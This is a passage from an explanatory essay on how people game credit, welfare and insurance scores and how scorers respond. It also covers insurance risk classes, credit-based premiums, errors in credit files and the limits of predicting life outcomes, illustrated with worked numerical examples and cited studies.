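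This burden is a classification harm because it exists even when every decision is correct. Making the decisions more accurate causes it. The lender could compromise with a cutoff of 630, where it lends to some unqualified people but no qualified applicant pays more than 50. Milli and colleagues think a compromise suits an aid agency after a disaster, because people in real need may find it very hard to change their records, while false claims use up aid that others need.

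Raising a score may also be harder for some groups than for others, because they have less money, time or good advice. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study a scorer that must apply one rule to two such groups. In the example, applicants whose points cost 10 each can raise their scores by only ten points. With a cut-off of 640, those who start between 620 and 629 are refused loans, although they are as qualified as the low-cost applicants who get them.

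A cut-off of 630 would sort the high-cost group perfectly, but the lender would then lend to unqualified low-cost applicants between 610 and 619. Going below 630 lets in more unqualified people from both groups, and going above 640 shuts out qualified people from both, so the lender will choose something in between. Hu and colleagues prove that mistakes within such a range always favour the low-cost group, because the lender accepts some of its unqualified members and rejects some qualified members of the high-cost group. A lender that loses much more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan will tend towards 640, which shuts out more qualified high-cost applicants. Correcting credit files would not help them, because the lender would still not know what each applicant had to pay to raise her score.

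Milli and colleagues looked for such effects in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so they had to raise their scores more to reach a cut-off. The difference in burden grew as the cut-off rose. This happened even when the researchers assumed that raising a score by a point was equally hard for everyone. They had no data on how hard it is to raise a score, so the study does not show how large the difference is.

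Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the lender uses a cut-off of 630 and then offers to pay half of the high-cost group's costs. Each point now costs everyone 5, so the lender can raise the cut-off to 640 and sort both groups perfectly. An applicant at 625 now pays 75 for fifteen points, whereas five points used to be enough and cost 50 in the high-cost group and 25 in the low-cost group. Only the lender gains. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, the scorer pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cut-off from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no applicant is better off.

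If the cut-off had been 640 all along, the same subsidy would help the high-cost applicant at 625, who used to be refused but could now get the loan for 75. So a subsidy is safest if the scorer promises not to raise the cut-off.

Lenders can also spare applicants the cost of raising their scores by making each extra point worth less than it costs. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers rules that accept people with some probability. Suppose a loan is worth 100 to an applicant and nobody at 610 or below gets one. Each point above 610 adds four percentage points to the chance of getting a loan, which reaches 100% at 635. An extra point is worth 4 and costs 5 or 10, so nobody pays to raise their score. An applicant at 620 has a 40% chance of a loan without spending anything. With a fixed cut-off of 640, she would have spent the loan's full value to get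 it, or been refused if she was in the high-cost group. The lender does worse, because it refuses some qualified people and lends to some unqualified ones. The scheme also fails if people can keep applying until they are accepted.

### Can a rule reward studying instead of cheating?

Some ways of raising a score are worth the effort, unlike those described so far, which only wasted money. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scorer can get people to improve instead of gaming the score. In their main example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. The student can raise both marks by studying, raise the test mark by cheating, or raise the homework mark by copying from the internet.

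Suppose a student's grade depends on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If each mark counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying raises the grade most as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of it, even though studying is not the quickest way to raise either mark.

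If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, no weights would work. The student could replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 20 minutes left to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the teacher can find weights that make studying the best choice if

(study's effect on test / cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework / copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1.

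The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. They also prove that if any rule under which a higher mark never lowers the score can get the student to study, a weighted sum can too. The scorer therefore doesn't need a formula more complicated than a scorecard for this purpose, though it needs the right data and weights.

Borrowers can face a similar choice. The woman with 100 points on the toy scorecard would gain 20 points by using less than half of her credit limit. If she owes $700 on a $1,000 limit, she can do this by repaying a little over $200, or by persuading the card company to raise the limit to a little over $1,400. Only the repayment reduces her debt. If the scorecard also gave points for owing less, repaying would earn her those points too, but raising the limit would not. Milli and colleagues note that, in practice, even creditworthy Americans routinely open new credit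 lines to raise their scores.

The scorer must know how each kind of effort affects the data, which is harder for a lender than for a teacher. It must also care about more than prediction, because the weights that best reward real improvement may not predict best. The scorer also decides what counts as improvement, which may not be what is good for the person. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who worries about a child-welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of food stamps or public housing. Families who know this may avoid help they need for fear that officials will see them as a danger to their children.

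### What people did in Colombia and Indonesia

Governments that cannot observe people's incomes often use a score based on things such as housing and possessions to decide who is poor. In Colombia, urban families qualified for welfare programmes if their poverty score was 47 or lower. Living standards vary gradually across a population, so without manipulation about as many records should fall just above 47 as just below it. Camacho and Conover (2011) examined 18 million urban records and found that a sharp break appeared at 47 after the government gave local officials the formula, with many more records on the eligible side.

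Officials were probably responsible for much of this, since they had the formula and the break was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive. Households manipulated the score too. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, quote anecdotal evidence from the Colombian study of people hiding assets and "borrowing and lending children". They put the manipulation at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

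The cut-off made the problem worse, because a single point at 47 could decide whether a family got any help. If help had shrunk gradually as the score rose, each point would have mattered less, as in the lottery for loans. Families at 48 were hardly better off than families at 47, so some of the people who cheated were nearly as poor as those who qualified.

Households can also give false answers without knowing the formula, if they guess what a question is for. In Indonesia, the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census it used to decide who should get aid. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues (2018), which found that this caused people to under-report their televisions by 16% in a later survey, but found no change in actual sales. This may be because it is easier to leave a television out of a survey answer than to give it up. The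 result suggests that gaming may distort the government's data more than it changes how people live, at least when nobody checks the answers.

### A test with Kenyan phone users

Kenyan lenders that score people on their phone records face a similar problem. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports that several digital lenders restricted lending after borrowers learned to manipulate their scores, which made it harder for honest borrowers to get loans too. But not all attempts to raise a score are wasteful. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account was to qualify for a bigger loan.

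The three researchers ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya to see whether a score can withstand gaming. They built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them based on that use. To measure how hard different habits are to change, they first offered randomly chosen rewards, for example for making more calls in a week. Participants found it easier to change how much they contacted others than how much others contacted them, and easier to send more texts than to make more calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much that length varied. People who described themselves as tech-savvy found the measures easier to manipulate.

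The researchers' model gives a simple formula for the response. Suppose a rule gives weight *β* to each text message, and the cost of sending more texts than usual rises with the square of the increase, at a rate set by *c*. A person who would normally send *x* texts sends

*x*′ = *x* + *β*/*c*.

If everyone can game a score equally easily, gaming does no harm to this kind of prediction. Suppose Ruth normally sends 50 texts a week and Peter 30, and each adds ten. They now send 60 and 40, and the scorer can subtract ten from both. But if adding texts is three times easier for Peter, he adds 30 while Ruth still adds ten. Both now send 60, and the scorer can no longer tell them apart. The harm therefore depends mostly on how much people differ in their ability to game. Gaming can even improve the prediction if the people the scorer is looking for are the best at it.

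An ordinary model uses the weights that work best on data from people who have no reason to change their behaviour. The researchers' "strategy-robust" model uses the weights that work best after people have changed their behaviour in response, so it relies less on behaviour that some people can easily fake. In the main test, participants received messages such as one offering up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Some also learned how the rule worked.

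*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), which has the latest full set of results, reports that disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% and that of strategy-robust models by 9.3%. These estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points respectively. They have also changed between versions, from 23% and about 8% in 2020 to 17% and 6% in 2023. In all three versions, the strategy-robust models lost about 35% to 40% as much performance as the standard ones.

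The experiment tested predictions of traits such as income and intelligence, not of loan repayment. The weekly payments were about the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan, so the incentive was realistic, but participants had no debt to repay. A borrower who plans to default may try harder to raise her score than a study participant.

### Should the scorer keep its rule secret?

Many firms try to prevent gaming by hiding the rule and retraining the model when its predictions get worse, which Björkegren and colleagues call the "industry approach". The firm learns about gaming only after it has made bad decisions, and retraining may never produce a stable rule, as with other predictions that change what they predict. Hardt and colleagues add that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out by watching who is accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that secrecy also gives insiders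 an advantage. In Colombia, a family that did not know the formula could game it only with an official's help.

A secret rule can hurt the scorer too. If the lender in the example raises its cut-off from 620 to 640 without telling anyone, a qualified applicant at 625 may think her score is still high enough. She doesn't buy any points, so the lender refuses her. If it had published the new cut-off, she could have paid 75 for a loan worth 100, and the lender would have gained a good customer. A lender that has already allowed for gaming therefore has less reason to keep its rule secret, and the Kenyan results suggest that it may lose only a modest amount by publishing the rule.

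However, a rule that resists gaming may give people little useful advice. The strategy-robust model gives less weight to whatever people can easily change. In the extreme case, a score based only on things nobody can change could be published safely, but applicants would find nothing they could improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan reject such a rule because it gives up the chance to encourage good behaviour.

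How serious this conflict is depends on what goes into the score. Disclosing that late payments lower a score does the lender little harm, because people can avoid the penalty by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. If a lender discloses that people who send more texts repay more often, applicants may send more texts, which does not make them better borrowers. Phone records contain many such correlations, so a lender that relies on phone records has more to lose from disclosure than one that relies on payment history.

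### When people misunderstand the rule

The basic model assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly to it. Milli and colleagues doubt this, and whether people do so affects which cut-off is best. Suppose 100 applicants fall in each ten-point band from 600 to 639, each point costs 5, and only half the applicants know how to buy points. With a cut-off of 620, the lender accepts 100 unqualified people who bought points. With a cut-off of 640, it refuses 100 qualified people who don't know that they need more points, or how to get them. If fewer than half the applicants know how to game the score, the higher cut-off causes more mistakes than it prevents.

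Knowledge of a rule may also spread over time. Self-published romance writers used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations. For such cases, Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off gradually as more people learn the rule. Those who learn it last, who may well be the people with the fewest contacts, would still be at a disadvantage. Milli and colleagues mention high-achieving students from poor families, many of whom don't apply to selective colleges even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them.

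More recent models allow for this kind of ignorance. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the data, and who aim for a reasonable chance of passing instead of always maximising their score. Other researchers have modelled people whose biases lead them to misperceive the rule. The job applicants who described themselves as more analytical made this kind of mistake, because they wrongly believed that the AI assessor preferred analytical people.

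People who are already above the cut-off can waste money raising their scores if they don't know where it is. Suppose an applicant with a score of 642 thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be 630 or 650, and each extra point costs her 5. If she does nothing, she has a half chance of a loan worth 100 to her, for an expected gain of 50. If she pays 40 for eight more points, she is sure to get the loan and gains 60, so she pays. If the cut-off is really 630, she has wasted the 40. The basic model leaves out this cost because it assumes that people who would be accepted anyway know this and spend nothing.

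## What do insurers' risk classes do to the people in them?

Insurers sort customers into risk classes, groups they treat as equally risky and charge the same price. They have long used age and sex to set prices, and customers can do nothing about either, whereas a borrower can raise her credit score.

### The same losses, divided differently

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 people against a loss of $100,000. Half of them face a 1% chance of the loss each year and half face a 3% chance. In an average year, five people in the first half and 15 in the second have the loss, so the insurer pays out $2 million. Leaving aside costs and profit, it can cover this by charging everyone $2,000 a year. This is risk pooling, in which people with different risks pay the same price, so people with lower risks help pay for the losses of people with higher risks.

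If the insurer can tell the two halves apart, it can charge each low-risk person $1,000 and each high-risk person $3,000, and it still pays out $2 million. Compared with the single price, each low-risk person pays $1,000 less and each high-risk person pays $1,000 more. The prediction is correct, so the extra $1,000 is a classification harm, and a more accurate prediction would only shift more money between policyholders. If the insurer could foresee exactly which 20 people would have the loss, it would charge them $100,000 each and everyone else nothing, so nobody would be insured.

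Many insurers and regulators think it is fair to charge people according to their expected losses, a principle known as actuarial fairness. As Kiviat explains in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), most American states adopted it in the early twentieth century, through laws against price differences that don't reflect expected losses and costs. An older view is that people buy insurance so that the lucky will pay for the unlucky.

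*Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) describes an economic argument for the older view that everyone should pay the same price. If half of buyers are low-risk and half are high-risk, someone who doesn't yet know which half she will be in faces a bill of either $1,000 or $3,000 under separate prices, but would pay $2,000 for certain under a single price. The single price therefore insures her against turning out to be high-risk. Once she learns that she is low-risk, it looks like a $1,000 tax.

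### When low-risk people leave

Low-risk people may refuse to pay that tax. Each has an expected loss of $1,000 a year and would pay something extra for certainty, but perhaps not another $1,000. Suppose 250 of the 500 drop their cover. The remaining 750 customers will have 17.5 losses in an average year, so the insurer must raise its price to about $2,330. At that price more low-risk people leave, and once they have all gone, the price is $3,000. Economists call this adverse selection. The single price then helps nobody, because the high-risk people pay exactly what they would have paid under separate prices, and the low-risk people have no insurance, although they would gladly have bought it for $1,000.

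A law that makes everyone buy insurance stops people from dropping it, but they can still switch insurers. If a rival can identify the low-risk people and offers them cover for $1,500, they will switch, and the first insurer will have to charge the rest $3,000. A single price for everyone therefore lasts only if all insurers have to charge it.

Separate prices can also reward care. Suppose a high-risk homeowner can cut her risk from 3% to 1% by spending $1,200 a year on upkeep, which prevents $2,000 of losses on average. If the insurer recognises the work, her price falls by $2,000 and she gains $800. If all 1,000 customers pay one price, her work lowers it by only $2, so she has little reason to do it. Classes can therefore reduce total losses as well as divide them differently. But this works only if the price depends on something that customers can change and that affects the risk. Customers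 cannot change their age, and paying off a credit card does not make a roof stronger.

### May insurers charge by sex?

Lawmakers have sometimes barred insurers from using facts that predict losses. According to Kiviat, some American states stopped life insurers from charging Black customers more than white ones as early as the 1880s, although Black Americans died younger on average.

The dispute over pricing by sex was mainly about pensions. Many pensions are paid as an annuity, an income that lasts until the person dies, so customers who live longer cost the insurer more. Women live longer than men on average, so an insurer that prices the sexes separately pays a woman less each month than a man with the same savings.

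In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles public employer that deducted about 15% more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension. The Court accepted that women as a group live longer, but it found the practice illegal because the law against sex discrimination at work protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. In *Norris* (1983), the Court also ruled out pension plans that took equal contributions but paid women less each month, even if an outside insurer calculated the payments. Both rulings concerned employers, so they did not stop insurers from using sex to price policies that people buy for themselves.

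The European Court of Justice went further in *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer organisation. An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex mattered to the risk. The court struck down the exceptions because they had no end date, and sex-based prices for new policies became illegal in December 2012. This left some women worse off, since young women had usually paid less than young men for car insurance.

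Finkelstein and colleagues had estimated beforehand what such a ban would do to British pensions. At the time, Britons with certain pension savings had to use much of the money to buy an annuity. In their model, more women than men are long-lived, and people know more about their own health than the insurer does. If everyone had to take the same annuity, as in a state pension, a ban would shift the equivalent of 7.1% of retirement savings to each woman.

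But insurers can redesign what they sell by offering everybody a choice between a steady income and one that starts higher and later falls. People who expect to die fairly young will prefer the second, so more men than women will choose it. The insurer can recover part of the old price difference this way without asking anyone's sex. Finkelstein and colleagues calculate that each woman would then gain only 2.1% to 4.1% of her savings, depending on how strongly people dislike risk.

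The ban would waste less than 0.04% of retirement savings, largely because men could not respond by refusing to buy an annuity. Finkelstein and colleagues expect more waste where men can refuse. British insurers mostly sold annuities with level payments, which are simpler than those in the model. When Finkelstein and colleagues allowed only annuities whose payments rise or fall at a constant rate, women gained about a third less and the waste rose to between 0.10% and 0.14% of savings.

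### Can people in a risk class act together?

Women could fight sex-based pensions because they already had organisations and could sue under a law against discrimination. The legal scholar Jonathan Simon argued in 1988 that actuarial classes tend to break up groups that could act together. An insurer may put a nurse, a retired sailor and a student in one class because their expected losses are the same. They will probably never meet, like people with the same credit score, so none of them is likely to see the price as something done to people like her.

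The sociologists Krippner and Hirschman criticise scores more than classes. *Comment and Reply* (Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, 2025), an exchange about their work, explains the difference. Members of an old-fashioned insurance class, such as unmarried men under 25, all have the same listed traits, so they can recognise one another and object. A score adds up points for many attributes, so people with the same total, like the two applicants with 100 points on the toy scorecard, need not share any of them.

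Brubaker thinks scoring should not count as classification. He argues that classification ties what people get to who they are, while scoring ties it to what their records show they have done. Lenders do set cutoff scores, but these vary by lender and product, so the people who miss them never become a lasting group.

Insurers use both classes and scores, and people can argue about a class in a way they can't about a score of 640. In September 2026, for instance, California's insurance commissioner proposed to stop car insurers from using marital status, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). Anyone can see whether that rule would affect them. Low scorers have mostly complained individually when their bills went up, and regulators and consumer groups took up their cause.

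### What a low credit score adds to a home insurance bill

In 1993 FICO introduced insurance scores, which use the same kind of credit records as its lending score but predict insurance losses. They were in wide use by 2005. Two recent studies of American home insurance differ widely on how much a low score costs homeowners.

*Penalized* (Birss, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2025), a report by two campaign groups, used 608,105 price quotes for a hypothetical typical homeowner. The quotes differed only in credit score and location. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used some 70 million policies that people had bought, and compared homeowners with similar cover, deductibles and locations.

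| | Birss and colleagues | Blonz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | quotes, August 2024 | premiums paid, 2024 |
| Low score | about 630 | below 671 |
| High score | about 820 | above 788 |
| Extra cost of a low score per year | $1,996 (99%) | about $550 (24% of the average premium) |

The quotes show how much more insurers would charge an otherwise identical customer with a worse score. Real low scorers may avoid part of the penalty by choosing insurers that give credit less weight, and the groups in the second study are also closer together. The second figure is the better guide to what people pay, but it may include differences unrelated to the score, such as past claims or discounts for buying car and home insurance together.

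In June 2021 Washington State's insurance commissioner barred insurers from using credit information, and in October a court overturned the rule. Insurers could comply by replacing the credit factor with a neutral one that kept their total income the same. Blonz and colleagues followed the same homeowners as their policies came up for renewal. Under the ban, premiums for people with the lowest scores fell by about $175 a year relative to those with middling scores, and premiums for people with the highest scores rose by about $100. The ban removed about 70% of the gap in premiums between low and high scorers, and the gap returned after the ban ended.

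As in the pooling example, money moved from one group to the other, without the damage that adverse selection can do. Homeowners did not change how much cover they bought, but the ban was brief and most mortgage lenders require insurance, so people could not easily drop their insurance. Low scorers did not become less likely to fall behind on their mortgages, which is unsurprising given how little they saved.

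The extra cost matters more where insurance is expensive. For low scorers, the average premium rose from 17% of mortgage payments in 2020 to 24% in 2024. Blonz and colleagues also found that a low score raised premiums by about as much as a high risk of natural disaster did.

### Do low scorers cost insurers more?

Insurers use credit scores to predict claims. Birss and colleagues object that insurers do not lend money and lose nothing when a customer stops paying, because they can cancel her policy. That is true, but it does not address whether scores predict claims. Blonz and colleagues had no claims records for individual policies, but they found that ZIP codes with lower average scores had more claims and higher losses relative to the amount insured, although the average claim was smaller.

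They break down what a customer is expected to cost in this way:

expected claims = chance of damage × cost of the damage × chance that the customer claims for it.

Credit seems to matter most for predicting whether people will claim after damage. Suppose two neighbours own identical houses, each with a 10% chance a year of damage for which the insurer would pay $3,000. One has savings and pays for the repairs herself half the time, so that her future premiums won't rise. The other has no savings and always claims. The first costs the insurer $150 a year on average and the second $300, though their houses are equally likely to be damaged. An insurer that charges the second neighbour more has predicted her costs correctly, but she pays more because she is more likely to use her insurance.

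The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Low scorers might also neglect repairs, but Blonz and colleagues found nearly the same percentage gap among homes less than 15 years old. They also tested whether insurers expected more disputed claims from low scorers, and found that the gap was no wider in states where insurers spent more on fighting claims. A comparison of ZIP codes cannot show which households made the claims, and the study does not cover car insurance.

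### Why legislators objected to a prediction that worked

Within a few years of the first insurance scores, most American regulators accepted that the scores predicted car insurance claims, but many regulators and legislators still thought them unfair. For *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, Kiviat analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the debates. Insurers argued that a price was fair if it matched expected costs, and complained that nobody had asked them to explain why other predictions worked. Policymakers wanted to know why the scores predicted claims so they could judge whether people with low scores deserved to pay more.

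Insurers said that credit scores predict claims because people who are careless with bills are also careless with cars. Some policymakers suspected instead that poorer drivers claim for small repairs that richer drivers pay for themselves. At a hearing in 2010, Congressman Al Green asked repeatedly whether credit scores predicted accidents or only claims, and a witness eventually admitted to having seen no study that showed they predicted accidents. The right explanation makes no difference to an insurer setting a price, but it mattered to policymakers. Most were willing to let insurers charge people more for being irresponsible, but many were unwilling to let them charge people more for being poor.

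They also asked why people had low scores. Some had lost a job or fallen ill. Others had avoided debt, like a Michigan legislator's grandparents, who paid cash for everything. Some scoring models lowered people's scores when a lender had failed to report how much they owed. Georgia's insurance commissioner asked, "How can you say that's a strike against them?" Black drivers were another concern. The Federal Trade Commission had reported in 2007 that more than a quarter of African Americans in its sample had scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% in the highest. The scores predicted losses within each racial group, so correcting errors would not have removed the difference in what the groups paid.

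Kiviat calls the policymakers' response de-commensuration, which means taking a single number apart to recover the differences it hides. A model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part tells insurers to make exceptions for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce, involuntary job loss or military service overseas. Divorce and military service are partly a matter of choice, so lawmakers were also protecting decisions they respected. Louisiana told insurers to ignore bad credit caused by Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. Such exceptions do not reach everyone they are meant for. Birss and colleagues point out that homeowners often have to ask for them in writing, and that most do not know credit affects their premiums.

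Someone has to pay for each exception. If the insurer in the pooling example charges 100 of its high-risk customers $1,000 instead of $3,000, it needs another $222 from each of the other 900. Kiviat found that policymakers readily said unlucky people did not deserve a surcharge, but rarely said lucky people did not deserve a discount. In 2006, polls suggested that Oregon's voters would ban credit scores in insurance. Insurers spent $5 million on a campaign against the ban, arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidise people with bad credit, and the ban failed.

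Ordinary Americans also judge data by more than whether it is predictive. Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* describes a national survey in which people rated how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use various kinds of information, from credit scores to web browsing. People drew strong moral distinctions between the kinds of information, even though the survey had told them that the data predicted claims or defaults.

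Few states ban credit scores in insurance outright. California, Maryland and Massachusetts forbid them in home insurance, and California, Hawaii and Massachusetts forbid them in car insurance. Most other states allow them with restrictions. Birss and colleagues note that average home premiums in the three states with bans are about half the national average. That does not show that bans keep prices down, because states also differ in storm risk and in how they regulate prices.

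The dispute over insurers' use of credit scores has revived as premiums have risen. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators challenged six insurers over the practice (Finkelstein, 2026, *Insurers under fire for using credit scores to set rates*). A Texas bill would ban the use of credit scores in pricing home and car insurance from January 2028 (Santiago, 2026, *Texas bill would kill credit scores in personal insurance pricing*).

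### Charging people for how they drive and live

Insurers can avoid some of these objections by measuring behaviour that affects the risk itself. With telematics, a device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records events such as sudden braking and sharp turns, and the insurer adjusts the price. Kiviat notes that regulators have hardly questioned this, probably because it seems obvious why dangerous driving predicts claims and why dangerous drivers should pay more. In July 2026 California's legislature was considering a bill to let car insurers give discounts for good driving, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026).

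Monitoring can reduce losses if it makes people drive better. Suppose the 1,000 people in the pooling example are drivers, and 100 of the high-risk ones drive so much more carefully when monitored that their risk falls from 3% to 1%. That prevents two losses a year, worth $200,000. The other 400 high-risk drivers still each pay $1,000 more than under the single price, and some may be unable to change what the device records. A nurse who drives home from night shifts may really be more likely to crash, and some regulators have asked whether people like her should pay more because of their work.

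Behaviour is even harder to separate from circumstance in health. If a life insurer gives discounts to people whose wristbands record 10,000 steps a day, a healthy person who already walks to work gets the discount without changing anything. Somebody with arthritis may miss the target however hard she tries. Her step count may predict her lifespan correctly, but she would be paying more partly because she is ill, even though the discount appears to reward habits.

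Voluntary discounts can also raise prices for people who refuse monitoring. Suppose 450 of the 500 low-risk drivers accept a tracking device and pay $1,000 each. The remaining 50 low-risk and 500 high-risk drivers will have 15.5 losses in an average year, so the insurer must charge them about $2,820 each. A careful driver who doesn't want her insurer to know where she goes used to pay $2,000, and now pays close to the $3,000 it costs to insure a high-risk driver.

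## How much of the harm comes from scores being wrong?

The careful driver who refuses a tracking device is overcharged because her insurer knows too little about her. Other people are charged more or refused because the data about them are false or measure the wrong thing. People who think inaccuracy is the main problem with scoring can point out that such mistakes are common, that they do the most harm to people who are poor or belong to a minority, and that correcting them does not require giving up scoring.

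### False entries and thin files

The best measurement of errors in American credit files is an old one, from a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, published in 2012. The FTC had 1,001 randomly selected people go through their reports from the three national credit bureaus with a trained helper. Of these, 262 (26%) found a possible error that could affect their credit, and 206 (21%) got a bureau to change something they disputed (FTC, *Report to Congress Under Section 319*, 2015). The changes altered the scores of 129 people (13%), more than half of them by fewer than 20 points. Only 52 people (5%) moved into a better risk category, where a lender might have offered them a cheaper car loan.

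The bureaus hold files on about 200 million people. If the sample was representative, 5% of them, or about 10 million, had an error large enough to affect what a lender would charge, and it could also affect how insurers and landlords treated them. The true figure may be higher, because the study confirmed an error only when the bureau agreed to change the file. A year later the FTC interviewed 121 people who had disputed entries that the bureaus left unchanged. Almost 70% still thought at least one entry was wrong, and half of those planned to drop the matter.

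More recent figures are less reliable. In Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in credit checkup study find errors* (2024), 44% of the volunteers who managed to check their reports said they had found an error, but people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports that 5 million people complained to the federal consumer finance regulator about the three bureaus in 2025 (NCLC, 2026), though a complaint is not a confirmed error.

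Newer systems also match people to the wrong records. Kenyan lenders often identify borrowers by phone number, and phone companies resell disused numbers. According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, the new owner of a number can inherit the previous owner's bad debt.

A credit file can also be accurate but contain too little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to mortgage data and measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a competitor of the FICO score, predicted default. Its AUC, a measure of how well a score separates people who default from those who don't, was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. To include people whom lenders had refused, they looked at whether applicants later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans.

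About half of the gap came from visible features of the files, such as few loans and short histories. The scoring formula, which is not allowed to take race into account, seems to explain little of the gap. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed it, and neither did machine learning with hundreds of variables.

A thin credit file can lead a lender to refuse someone it would accept if it knew more. Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose risk of default is below 7%. Half of its 100 applicants have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk. If the lender can tell them apart, it makes 50 loans. If their files are too thin for that, it gives all 100 a risk score of 10%, which is still calibrated, and refuses everyone.

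Blattner and Nelson estimated a model of mortgage lending to see how much such noise matters. In the model, lenders approve about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Making the scores equally precise for both groups raises the approval rate of minority applicants by 8 percentage points, which closes about half the gap. Nearly half the gain comes from lenders no longer rejecting applicants they would have accepted had they known the applicants' true risk.

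For low-income applicants, however, equal precision raises approvals by only 0.8 points. Better information can also lead a lender to refuse people it used to accept, as happened when the toy scorecard gained a fourth characteristic. Blattner and Nelson's model also leaves out interest rates, so it does not measure how much noise adds to what borrowers pay. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* that fair-lending enforcement gives too little weight to how well scores work for different groups.

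### What Kenyan lenders claim for their scores

Lenders may also think their scores are better than they are. They often report ranking power as a Gini coefficient, which is the AUC on a different scale:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1.

The Gini coefficient measures how well a credit score ranks borrowers by risk, from 0 for random ranking to 1 for perfect ranking. A product lead at a Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that he had seen scorecards with a Gini of 80% to 85% (an AUC of at least 0.9) followed by default rates that the researchers put at 10% to 30%. They think defaults should have been 3% to 6% with scores that good.

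That does not follow from the Gini alone, because the default rate also depends on who applies and where the lender sets the cut-off. A lender that accepts everybody will have the same default rate however good its score is. But the claim does look inflated compared with the figures from a data scientist at a large Kenyan bank, who told the researchers that a Gini of 0.6 is good for existing customers and 0.3 is decent for new ones.

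One start-up's first model relied mostly on how much money passed through applicants' accounts, and only about 20% of the borrowers it selected repaid. People who moved a lot of money did not care about small penalties on tiny loans. Mistakes like this harm borrowers as well as lenders, because someone who gets a loan she cannot repay may end up on a defaulters' list. A Kenyan official said such listings last seven years.

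### How predictable is a life?

Even very detailed data may not make individual lives predictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since their children were born, around 2000. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected up to the child's ninth birthday. They also had the results at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half. The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and whether the family had trouble paying for basic needs.

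The organisers, led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, published the results in 2020. They scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of guessing the average for everyone),

so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best predictions reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams used the methods of 2017, and newer ones might do better. But complicated models beat the simple one by so little that the limit probably lay in the data, or in the lives themselves, as it mostly lay in the files in Blattner and Nelson's study.

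Forecasts of how a child or family will turn out deserve much less trust than a lender's forecasts. A lender has an easier job because it predicts one kind of event over a year or two, mostly from records of the same kind of event.

### When arrests stand in for crimes

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but the program actually predicts who will be arrested again, because nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes.

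Suppose 1,000 people leave prison in each of two groups, and 400 in each group commit another crime. The police arrest 100 of the offenders in the first group and 200 in the second. A score trained on these arrests will put the risk of reoffending at 10% in the first group and 20% in the second. It will pass any check that uses arrest records, although the true rate is 40% in both groups. More arrest records would only make the score better at predicting arrests.

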